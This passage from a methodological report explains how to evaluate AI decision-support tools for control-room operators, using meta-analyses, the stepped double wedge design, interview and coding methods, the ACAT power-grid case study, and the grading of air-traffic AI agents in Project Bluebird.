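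More explanation had no significant overall effect and, if anything, lowered agreement. It tended to help when the AI aimed for a distance close to the one the controller usually chose, and to hurt otherwise. This is plausible, because a controller who sees the intended distance can more easily tell when it isn't the preferred one. The evidence is tentative, though, because seven measures, three amounts of explanation, two conflicts and two countries allowed 84 comparisons between the two kinds of controller. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction.

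The biggest gap in the evidence on whether AI makes a difference is that nobody in the main experiment worked without it. The conflicts that controllers had resolved by hand can't serve as the comparison, because they always came first and involved a different task. The experiment shows which advice controllers preferred, but not whether they separated aircraft better with advice than without it.

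### Operator alone, AI alone, and both together

Testers should measure the operators alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases. If operators solve 90% alone, the AI solves 95% alone, and operators with the AI solve 93%, the tool has helped, but operators didn't follow some of its correct advice. Testers who hadn't measured the AI alone would see only the improvement.

Testing the AI alone requires a rule that turns its output into a decision, such as always carrying out the top-ranked plan. The cases also have to include problems the AI can't detect. In the Elm case, following this rule would mean carrying out Plan B, which involves switching where the crew is working. Without such problems, the test would make the AI alone look better than it would be in a real control room.

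Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, followed with 1,955 results from 420 papers, this time only on generative AI. Both express differences as Hedges' g, which is close to the d used above:

| Humans with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
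|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of humans alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better alone. This comparison is slightly unfair to people working with AI in small experiments, because the better of two measured scores is often better partly by luck.

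The effect of combining humans and AI depends heavily on which is stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the earlier analysis, combinations gained 0.46 over the better of the two where humans were stronger and lost 0.54 where the AI was stronger. The losses occurred in decision tasks, which make up most of control-room operators' work, while content-creation tasks had significantly better results. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments did not assign this division of work at random, so it may not be the cause, but it would be worth testing with operators.

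Neither average predicts the result for a particular control room, because more than 90% of the variation between results in *AutoAnalysis* reflects real differences between experiments. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. *AutoAnalysis* excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so many existing control-room tools would not qualify.

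If operators working with the AI do worse than the AI alone, that is a reason to find out why they reject good advice, or whether checking it takes them too long. It is not sufficient reason to remove the operator, because a few cases in which the operator prevented a disaster may not show in the average.

### Students or professionals?

Results also depend on who takes part. In *AutoAnalysis*, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. Students are much easier to recruit than operators. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* had 204 students control simulated air traffic, far more people than most control rooms employ.

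Tests with students can show that a screen is confusing or that one version of a tool is slower to use than another. They are less suited to measuring how much a tool would improve real operation. Experienced operators gain less than students if they already know what the tool suggests, but they may gain more if they can correct a flawed plan that a student would have to reject.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, and then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to see whether the findings carried over. Testers of AI tools could likewise eliminate weak designs with students, then test only the best one with operators. Licensed crews are hard to get, but *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three full-scope simulator studies with them.

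Testing professionals can change the conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear crews and did not find the predicted trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when automation fails. The crews' skill may explain this, but so may the more realistic tasks or, if the critics are right, the small sample.

### Four effects of repeated use

The comparisons so far give the tool's effect as a single number, although operators change as they use it. They may learn when it is wrong, stop checking it, or start to ignore it. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined such changes, even though people used the algorithm more than once in every trial.

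Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given moment. Each compares the results of people with different histories:

| Effect | These people | Compared with these |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Have had the tool all along | Have never had it |
| Immediate | Get the tool now for the first time | Have never had it |
| Habituation | Have had the tool all along | Get it now for the first time |
| Skilling | Had the tool until now and have just lost it | Have never had it |

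The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the people who get the tool for the first time cancel out:

(always − never) = (first time − never) + (always − first time)

Suppose a company follows operators for ten weeks and records the percentage of test cases they solve. The numbers are invented:

| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80 | 81 | 82 |
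| First time this week | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| Had it all along | 88 | 85 | 81 |
| Just lost it | – | 79 | 75 |
| **Immediate effect** | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| **Habituation effect** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **Global effect** | +8 | +4 | −1 |
| **Skilling effect** | – | −2 | −7 |

By week 10, the early benefit has disappeared. Newcomers still gain 8 points from the tool, so the tool is no worse. But operators who have used it all along now do slightly worse than those who never had it, and much worse once they lose it. The average global effect over these three weeks is still almost +4, so a reader who saw only the average would recommend the tool. A before-and-after study would also look favourable, because operators with the tool solve 81% in week 10, compared with 80% for operators without it in week 1. That comparison leaves out the improvement among operators without the tool, who solve 82% by week 10.

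The opposite pattern, an immediate loss followed by a gain, suggests that operators need time to learn the tool. Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice before people use the tool for actual decisions, or an interface that is easier to learn. A single simulator session after a short introduction mostly measures the immediate effect, so a company relying on it could reject a tool that would have become useful, or buy one whose benefit soon fades.

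The four effects don't show why operators changed. A negative habituation effect can mean that operators accept all the tool's proposals or have stopped reading them. These problems need different remedies, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend follow-up interviews.

The skilling effect measures the loss of human skill, which many people worry about. It requires a comparison with people who never had the tool. The related experiment with 204 students lacks this comparison because its two groups had lower and higher degrees of automation.

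### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving operators the tool at different times and also taking it away at different times. They call this design a stepped double wedge. With five weeks, there are ten schedules: always, never, four starting dates and four stopping dates. Four of them are enough to show how week 3 works:

| Schedule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
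|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | – |
| Start in week 3 | – | – | tool | tool | tool |
| Stop in week 3 | tool | tool | – | – | – |
| Always | tool | tool | tool | tool | tool |

In week 3, these rows contain exactly the histories that the four effects compare. Operators are assigned to schedules at random, so they should otherwise be similar.

This design needs many participants. For 100 people and five weeks, the proposed formula assigns roughly 15 people to never having the tool, 12 to always having it, 42 to the four starting dates and 30 to the four stopping dates. In the last week, the estimate of the global effect uses only the 27 people in the "never" and "always" groups, whereas a trial with two simple groups would use all 100. Someone who starts in week 3 contributes to the estimates as a person without the tool in weeks 1 and 2 and as a first-time user in week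 3, but not after that.

Randomly mixing assisted and unassisted cases for each person is cheaper, and 52 of the reviewed trials did this, but it can give the wrong answer. If half the cases come without the tool, people build up only part of the habit they would form in daily use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing reliance, suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time and constant use would eventually make people agree with it 20 percentage points more often. This habit would raise their success rate by 16 points under constant use but by only 8 in the mixed trial, so the trial would underestimate the long-term benefit by 8 points.

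With few participants, random error in the double wedge outweighs this advantage. In simulations of growing reliance, the double wedge's overall estimate became more accurate than the mixed design's at about 175 participants if habit had a strong influence, and at about 3,700 if habit had a weak influence.

### From medical decisions to continuous control

More than half of the reviewed trials were about medicine, and the framework fits a doctor who sees one patient after another. In the framework, each decision has two options and the algorithm recommends one, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right option. That is why growing reliance was beneficial in the example above. But a control-room operator who rejects Plan B still has to find a plan that works.

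Each decision in a control room also affects later ones. If an operator relieves line 14 at 12:50, the grid is easier to manage at 15:00. Operators who have had the tool all afternoon may therefore do better because it has left them an easier grid, even if their own behaviour hasn't changed, and the calculation would count this as habituation. Testers can avoid the problem by treating a whole scenario as one decision and resetting the simulator between scenarios. They then learn how operators change from session to session, but not how they change over a long shift.

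The framework also assumes that operators don't influence each other, but in a control room, one operator who distrusts the tool can change the whole shift's habits within a day. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning schedules to whole sites in such cases. That may work for a hospital group with dozens of sites, but a grid company may have only one or two control rooms. The algorithm also has to stay the same throughout, which rules out tools that learn from feedback. The framework doesn't cover language models that answer in free text.

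A smaller version is feasible in a simulator. Twenty-four operators could work through five sessions, twelve with the tool and twelve without it, and half of each group could switch for a sixth. This would put six people in each of the four histories. Comparing two groups of six can reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, so testers would notice a large loss of skill but could easily miss a moderate one. Each operator's score from an earlier session would help separate the effects of the switch from differences in ability.

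## What do expert interviews find that metrics miss?

Test scores can show that operators do worse after weeks with a tool, but not why. Asking them is usually the quickest way to find out. Interviews also reveal things nobody thought to measure, such as a maintenance log the tool can't see.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) cites an emergency dispatch AI that had impressive scores but failed to improve people's decisions once it was in use. The study examined a critical care desk in Wales before anyone built a tool for it. Two people there watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a specialist team to about 15 incidents. Because an outsider can watch such decisions without understanding them, the researcher also talked with staff away from the desk. The study found three key decision steps and concluded that AI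 would help most at the first. A developer who started from the most visible decision, sending a team, might have built a tool for the wrong step.

### Four ways to ask

In a think-aloud session, operators say what they are thinking while they work. This records thoughts they would forget within minutes, such as a plan they dismissed after two seconds. But talking takes attention, and it changes breathing, which disturbs heart measurements. Operators also fall silent when they are busiest. The method is fairly rare. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a review of studies of how medical experts think at work, found only four studies that used it.

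A debrief takes place right after a scenario and suits questions about particular actions in the log, but people can't always tell what influenced them. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), participants controlled simulated drones with and without support features that adapted to where they looked. Most did not attribute differences between their two trials to these features.

Semi-structured interviews usually last about an hour and cover ordinary work, including workarounds that no single test scenario would reveal. For *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 control-room operators at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. Most could share their screens to demonstrate their answers, which is a good way to check whether people work as they say they do.

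In the critical decision method, an interviewer helps an expert reconstruct one difficult past case. It was the most common method in the medical review, with 36 studies. Interviewers use it to find the cues that experts notice and less experienced colleagues miss, according to *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition*. The expert briefly describes the incident, then draws a timeline. The interviewer asks about each point on the timeline and ends with "what if" questions. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* followed these four steps. In control rooms, the method lets testers study rare events that would be hard to stage. It reveals little about routine work, so *Designing for implementation*, a study of hospital trauma care, combined it with a second interview technique for ordinary cases.

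### A short question guide

Someone who hears "Why don't you trust the tool?" will probably answer with a general opinion. It is better to start with events and work towards the reasons. After the test case with line 14, an interviewer could ask:

1. What was the first sign that you had to make a decision?
2. What happened after that? Please draw a timeline.
3. At 12:51 you opened the maintenance log. What were you looking for?
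4. What did you expect to happen if you did nothing?
5. Which other plans did you consider, and what ruled them out?
6. What did the tool's advice change, if anything?
7. What might a newly qualified operator have missed?
8. What would you have done if the forecast had arrived ten minutes later?

Interviewers can check operators' answers about events against the log. If those answers are wrong, interviewers should also be cautious about the reasons operators give. Questions should not reveal that the operator made a mistake. "Why didn't you check the log?" implies that the operator should have, and invites an excuse.

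Interviewers should ask everyone the main questions if they want to count the answers. The interview guide in *Decision-making by medical officer in charge during major incidents* has eleven questions, but only five came up in every interview. If few people mention a topic covered by the other six, it may be because they weren't asked about it.

### Whom to ask, and when to stop

With eight users, as at TenneT, testers can interview everyone. In a larger control room, they should choose people from different shifts and with different experience, including someone who has stopped using the tool.

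Many researchers recruit experts by starting with people they know and asking them to suggest others. This is a practical way to reach busy specialists, but people may recommend colleagues who think as they do. Svensson (2025) recruited 18 experts on Nordic power control rooms this way for *Being in Control*, and only nine had ever worked as operators. The experts reported that volatile power supply had shifted the work from monitoring to action, but they expected automation to make it more passive again. Logs could not record that expectation, though it is a forecast and may turn out wrong.

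Researchers then code the transcripts by labelling each passage according to its content, for example "checks the advice in another system". For *ATCion* (2026), a study of radio communication between pilots and air traffic control, two researchers independently looked for themes in interviews with seven pilots, then discussed and refined the codes until they agreed. This method produces a shared interpretation but doesn't show how much the two researchers disagreed at the start.

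To measure agreement, both coders have to label the same passages before they discuss them. Suppose each applies a code to 15 of 100 passages, and they choose the same ten. They agree on 90 passages, counting the 80 that neither labelled. That sounds impressive, but with such a rare code they would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.15² + 0.85²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255 = 0.61

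A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.61, the coders should review the ten disputed passages and define the code more precisely.

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, when further interviews add almost nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one analysis of 60 interviews in which the themes had appeared by the twelfth, and others that needed 20 to 40 interviews because they covered several places and cultures. It also cites a rule of analysing ten interviews, then continuing until three in a row bring no new theme.

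*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* proposes a calculation:

New information = new codes in the latest interviews / codes in the first set of interviews × 100

If the first four interviews produce 40 codes and the next two add five, the new information is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the two after that add one, it is 2.5%, below the common threshold of 5%. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of care homes, new codes fell quickly, from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none in the fifth.

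Saturation means only that similar people have stopped giving new answers to the same questions. Interviews with eight day-shift operators can reach saturation without anyone mentioning what happens at night. A hazard that only one person mentions can still be serious, even if it adds few codes to the analysis.

### One engineer, seven scenarios and ACAT

The study of ACAT, the early AI tool for clearing N-1 violations, combined interviews with almost every measure covered so far. Wenskovitch and colleagues ran the study in a replica control room at PNNL with one participant. Working operators were hard to recruit during the COVID pandemic, and the study took three part-days. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had real-time control-room experience.

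He trained on the first day, because he knew neither the tool nor the simulated grid. He then worked through seven scenarios with and without ACAT, never seeing the same one twice in a day. He could try a plan on one console before carrying it out on another, which stood in for the live grid. A paper manual was always available. The table shows his results on the live console. For the runs without the AI, it uses his first attempt. The penalties are the two PNNL scores described earlier, one for how much he changed and one for the violations he left.

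| Scenario | Seconds, without / with AI | Action penalty, without / with AI | System penalty, without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, easy: high voltage in the north | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| E2, easy: high voltage in the west | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| E3, easy: overloaded lines | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| M4, medium: lost transformer | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| M5, medium: risk of voltage collapse | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
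| M6, medium: voltage collapse | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
| H7, hard: close to a blackout | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 0.9 / 0 |

M4 looks like the clearest success, but practice or ordinary variation could explain a good part of the improvement. With ACAT, the participant cleared every violation with half the action penalty, though he took almost twice as long and checked the system more often. He had already solved M4 once without ACAT. He also solved it another time without ACAT, in 150 seconds and with a penalty of 285. The penalties for these two attempts differed by 84 points, almost half of the 187-point reduction with ACAT.

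E3 is less dramatic but in one respect better evidence, because the participant used the AI first, so practice should have favoured the later attempt without it. The action penalty was still 14% lower with the AI.

Some of the other figures have little to do with ACAT. In E2, the action penalty almost quadrupled with the AI, but it was also 296 in a repeat without the AI, so the participant very likely used the same solution both times. In E1, his time was zero seconds because he remembered the answer.

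Even the average time depends on which attempts are included. The table's figures give an average of 485 seconds without the AI and 467 with it, but including the three repeat attempts lowers the average without the AI to 393. Wenskovitch and colleagues found no significant effect of ACAT on time (p = 0.69).

### Heart rate, workload and trust

Heart-rate variability suggested more strain with ACAT in E2, M5 and H7, and on some measures in M6. M4 was the only scenario in which every heart measure suggested more strain without ACAT. Results for E3 were mixed, and E1 was too short to analyse. The paper gives two accounts of H7, one of higher strain with ACAT and one of similar strain in both trials.

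Ratings on the workload questionnaire differed very little overall. The average ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all between 1.3 and 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. The largest difference was in M4, where the participant rated the trial with ACAT as more demanding, although his heart data suggested the opposite. His rating seems more plausible because he also spent twice as long on that trial, but two trials by one person are too few to be sure.

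He trusted ACAT less than the written procedures. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated every aspect of trust lower for ACAT, with averages of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, against 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. The exceptions were M6, where he had little faith in either, and M5, his first scenario, where he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as the procedures'. Those ratings for ACAT dropped by the second scenario. The lowest of the four ratings for understanding, 1.9, was for the statement that he understood how ACAT would assist with his decisions.

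### What the debrief explained

From these numbers, a developer might conclude that ACAT needed a better explanation of its algorithm. The participant's comments pointed to other problems.

ACAT identified equipment by bus number, a bus being one of the 118 connection points in the grid model. Operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before using it. The participant reported that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than carrying out his own solution.

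He also objected to ACAT's recommendations. It proposed load shedding (deliberately cutting off customers) far too often. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he got through all the scenarios without it. ACAT too seldom proposed raising the output of power stations, and it never proposed switching lines or starting idle plants, which are common remedies. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making such a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust if its advice doesn't improve.

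The participant avoided using ACAT in many of the trials in which he had it. This is the most important finding for anyone reading the table, and Wenskovitch and colleagues cite it as one reason why his performance hardly differed between the two conditions. The trials "with AI" therefore partly measure the effect of having ACAT available but not using it, and they can't show how well an operator would do by following its advice.

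The debrief also helped interpret the heart data. The participant did not feel he had seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability, and the researchers suggest the extra strain came from thinking hard about whether to believe it. This explanation is plausible but untested. To protect the workload measurements, the researchers had not asked him to think aloud, but they talked with him during the trials, which may have affected his breathing.

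The operator's worst mistake was skipping a switching step in M6. Asking him would not have revealed it, because he was confident that the step wasn't needed. He gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every trial, including M6. The mistake showed up only in the system penalty, which was 79.

With one participant, the study can't estimate how much ACAT helps or harms operators in general. But one expert is enough to discover that a tool uses the wrong names, and developers can fix that before using scarce operator time on a larger experiment.

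### Sessions in TenneT's control room

Koster studied operators in a working control room, where nobody could repeat a scenario or pause events. He watched eight TenneT operators over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with two senior and two regular operators. He could not film or take photographs, so he relied on handwritten notes and sketches. Operators thought aloud where possible, and he saved his questions for calm moments. Some of their explanations therefore came from short-term memory rather than from thinking aloud as they acted.

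What operators need from a tool turned out to depend on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. Koster and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| | Real time | Later the same day | The day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | High | Medium | Low |
| Forecast uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| What the operator needs | One plan that works, quickly | Several plans to apply in stages, with their costs and risks | A way to explore different forecasts without committing to a plan |

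Which metrics make sense depends on how far ahead the operator is deciding. A short decision time is useful when a line is overloaded now, but a day ahead it may mean that the operator looked at only one forecast. A low acceptance rate of AI recommendations could also be a good sign a day ahead, when it is often too early to choose.

Someone who read only the log of one incident could badly misjudge the operator. A line's load rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator decided to wait and prepare a backup plan. At 120%, he tested two switching plans, and neither was sufficient. Redispatch would have been too slow, so he isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security. He then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution. Koster's account shows that he knowingly chose to wait and to give up N-1 security,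 but a reaction time measured from 110% would make him look slow, and a score based on N-1 violations would penalise the isolation.

Operators may also do nothing because they expect electricity prices to make producers cut their output. In a log, this looks the same as failing to notice the problem.

Two half-shifts in a room that handled only part of the Dutch grid are limited evidence for a general theory of what operators need. The design of the three situations also drew on earlier research, not just these sessions. The link between time pressure and the kind of help operators want is plausible, but staff at other control rooms should check it before building it into a tool.

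### How air traffic controllers live with false warnings

Air traffic controllers already use software that warns them of possible conflicts. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

One controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were false, so controllers had to learn to filter them out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output correct but remembered the situations in which it had misled them. The paper doesn't name the tools, so the two controllers may have been describing different ones.

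Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is and isn't dependable "trust contours". An average trust rating hides them, because a controller who knows exactly when to doubt a tool can give it the same score as one who is vaguely unsure about everything.

Controllers also share tips within their shift team, and teams use the same equipment in different ways. A test with one team may therefore partly measure that team's habits.

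Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools can be useful without being perfect if controllers recognise the tools' weak spots. The interviews show that controllers believe they can do this, but not how often they dismiss a real conflict along with the false ones. The tools were also existing software, not the AI agents that the research project is developing.

### Where interviews mislead

Hindsight affects every account of a past case. An operator who knows that the line held may remember being sure it would. Interviewers can reduce the problem by replaying the screen as it looked at the time and asking what the operator expected, before discussing the outcome. The critical decision method is especially vulnerable to this because the incident may be years old and the expert may have told the story many times.

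People also tend to be polite about a tool when its developer is in the room. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 people in Bangalore for *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The figure may not apply to experienced operators, but the situation is common. Koster's mentor at TenneT, for example, had led the work on GridOptions. An outside interviewer is better, and participants shouldn't know which version is new. Criticism made to a tool's developers probably deserves more weight than praise. The ACAT participant's complaints are an example, because PNNL had developed the tool.

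Operators find some of their skills hard to put into words. Koster saw them glance at a grid map that looks like a tangle to an outsider and immediately recognise where problems were building up. When asked how they do it, they may give a textbook answer that leaves out what they actually use. Having them point at the screen can help, as can showing the same map to a beginner and comparing what the two notice.

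In a group debrief, a senior operator who speaks first can influence what everyone else says. Testers can have everyone write down their answers before the discussion, and interview junior staff separately. When they analyse the transcripts, they should count how many people raised a point, not how often it was mentioned, because one talkative person can mention it ten times.

Finally, liking a tool is different from performing well with it. The ACAT participant distrusted the tool in E3 and M4, yet had lower action penalties with it in both. In *Eyes on the Mission*, everyone enjoyed the experiment, and participants compared it to a game, but enjoyment alone doesn't show that the support features improved their decisions. Preferences matter for whether operators will use a tool at all, and testers should report them as evidence of that.

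### From a remark to a test

An interview finding becomes useful for testing once someone can say what would prove it wrong. "The bus numbers are annoying" can't fail. "Operators find the right equipment faster by substation name" can. The table gives tests for some of the findings above:

| Finding | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| ACAT uses bus numbers | Show the same advice with numbers and with names | Time until the operator selects the right equipment |
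| ACAT sheds load too often | Run ACAT alone on many grid states | Share of its load-shedding proposals that the manual forbids |
| ACAT never proposes starting an idle plant | A case in which that is the best remedy | Share of operators who find it anyway |
| Grid operators wait for prices to relieve congestion | A case in which producers cut output in one version but not in the other | Whether the operator has a backup plan and starts it in time |
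| Controllers weed out false warnings | Traffic with many false warnings and a few real ones | Real conflicts solved in time, and false warnings dismissed |

The second test is easy to automate for voltage problems because a program can check each proposal against the manual in the ACAT study. The manual allows load shedding only if a failure would push the voltage below 90% of its normal value or break a regional transfer limit, and only if the voltage could collapse. If ACAT proposed load shedding in 30 of 200 cases and the manual allowed it in six of them, 80% of those proposals would break the rules.

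Suppose twelve operators each locate ten pieces of equipment, half by bus number and half by name, and typically need 22 seconds with numbers and 9 with names. A plan with six actions would then be 78 seconds quicker with names. That matters when the deadline is 15 minutes away, so the developers should switch to names. But in M4, the participant took 450 seconds longer with the AI than without it, and translating numbers could explain only a small part of that delay. The rest would have another cause, perhaps the extra checks he made because he didn't believe the advice.

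The operators who take this test should not be the ones who raised the problem, since they already know what the testers hope to find. A short debrief afterwards is worthwhile. If the new version is faster but operators still ignore the tool, the names were a flaw but not the reason they ignored it.

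## Can expert judgement be turned into a reliable grade?

Experts grade a performance by watching it and applying criteria written beforehand, whereas in an interview they say what they notice and the questions can change along the way. Having set criteria makes it possible to compare operators or versions of a tool, although graders may overlook anything the criteria leave out.

### From an opinion to a grade

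If a form only asks for "situation awareness, 1 to 4", every grader has to imagine what a 3 looks like. A behaviourally anchored scale describes it. For the test case with the crew in Elm substation, a scale for checking the AI's advice could look like this:

| Grade | What the grader sees |
|---|---|
| 4 | The operator opens the maintenance log before choosing a plan and rules out switching in Elm |
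| 3 | The operator chooses Plan B, then finds the crew and changes the plan before confirming it |
| 2 | The operator tries Plan B in the power-flow simulation but confirms it without opening the log |
| 1 | The operator confirms Plan B without any check |

Graders should work independently, like researchers who code interviews. If possible, they also shouldn't know whether the operator had the AI tool. This is called blinding, and it keeps graders who expect the tool to help from seeing an improvement that isn't there. They should also justify each grade in writing, so that someone else can check it against the recording.

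The FAA developed such a form in the 1990s to test new air traffic systems in simulators. *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form* (Sollenberger, Stein and Gromelski, 1997) describes 24 scales with eight levels each. The researchers had tried ten levels, but observers couldn't tell neighbouring levels apart. Six supervisors and training specialists spent four days learning the simulated airspace and the form, partly by grading practice recordings and discussing why their grades differed. They then graded 20 one-hour recordings.

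Observers' agreement on the overall score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 means none. On individual scales it ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and the least reliable scale covered noticing when pilots departed from their instructions. Earlier research with pairs of observers found agreement between 0.06 and 0.72. The overall figure of 0.90 may be too high, because the recordings showed only four controllers, and observers who had already watched a controller twice probably had an opinion before the third recording began.

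The grades also correlated with logged measures, most strongly with the number of radio transmissions (−0.63). Controllers who made fewer transmissions tended to get better grades. Even this measure accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the grades, so the observers either saw things the logs didn't record or made errors in grading.

A form that works for one job may not work for a similar one. In *The development and evaluation of a behaviorally based rating form*, Vardaman and Stein (1998) adapted the scales for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Agreement among nine supervisors was "somewhat low", but each supervisor's grades were stable over time, so each was probably applying a personal standard.

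### Machine Basic Training

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. The project is developing AI agents that might one day propose instructions to controllers. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues reported on Machine Basic Training, which grades such agents with the assessment NATS uses for trainee controllers at the end of a five-month course.

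The course covers six competencies. Instructors grade the agents on four of them:

| Competency | What instructors look for | Graded for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would stay apart without further instructions | Yes |
| Controlling | Headings, climbs and descents are effective and well timed | Yes |
| Planning | The controller sees conflicts coming and prepares for them | Yes |
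| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed with the neighbouring sector | Yes, but the agreements are fixed in advance |
| Communication | Radio messages are clear and use the correct phrases | No |
| Human factors | The trainee has a good attitude and recovers from mistakes | No |

The scale has four levels. "Fully achieved" needs no comment, "mostly achieved" allows minor errors, "partly achieved" means significant errors and cause for concern, and "not achieved" means major errors or a lack of technique. These descriptions are the same for every competency, so the grader must use more judgement than with the Elm scale.

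Agents can practise on about 30 exercises but, like trainees, do not see the final exercises in advance. Each agent controls traffic in three final exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each exercise, grades the four competencies and writes a report. A certified assessor reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory, and the agent passes only if all four are. There is no fixed pass mark. A candidate is unlikely to fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for repeating it in several exercises.

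### How well did the instructors agree?

To test whether instructors agreed, Carvell and colleagues mixed replays of human trainees and AI agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour (approximate) runs. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64.

Spearman's correlation compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Kendall's W measures agreement within a whole group, from 0 to 1. In this invented example, three instructors rank four runs from best (1) to worst (4):

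| Run | Instructor 1 | Instructor 2 | Instructor 3 | Total | Distance from average total (7.5) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The squares add up to 29. If all three instructors had chosen the same order, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squares would have added up to 45. Kendall's W is the first sum divided by the second, 29 / 45 = 0.64. For m instructors and n runs without ties, the general formula is:

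W = 12 × sum of squares / (m² × (n³ − n))

The same W means more when more people take part. If instructors ranked the runs at random, W would average 1/m, which is 0.33 for three instructors but only 0.14 for seven. The mean correlation between pairs follows directly from W:

Mean correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.47 for the three invented instructors. For seven instructors with a W of 0.64, it gives 0.58, very close to the 0.59 that Carvell and colleagues report. Their W and their 0.59 therefore count as one piece of evidence. It is good evidence that the instructors saw real differences between runs, because agreement fell far below these values when the researchers shuffled the grades.

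A correlation of 0.59 is too low to let one instructor's grade for one run decide anything important. Averaging several instructors' grades is much more reliable because their individual quirks partly cancel out. A standard estimate for the average of k graders is:

Reliability = k × 0.59 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.59)

That is about 0.81 for three graders and 0.91 for seven. A panel of this size could rank several agents or show that a new version is better than the old. When the agents were assessed, one instructor watched each run and one assessor then gave a verdict. Carvell and colleagues don't report whether a second assessor would have reached the same verdicts.

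Both measures compare only the order of the runs, so they can't detect an instructor who grades everyone one level too low. The researchers also calculated a measure that can detect this, and the result was similar. But agreement on grades for licensed operators would probably be lower, because they differ less from each other than trainees and prototype agents do.

The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. This doesn't rule out prejudice, since instructors who all distrust machines would also agree with each other. Mixing agent and trainee replays helps only if the instructors can't tell which are which, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew.

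### Why agents failed without a near miss

The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts and on training material. Falcon searches for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm. The table shows the assessor's verdicts, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
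| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

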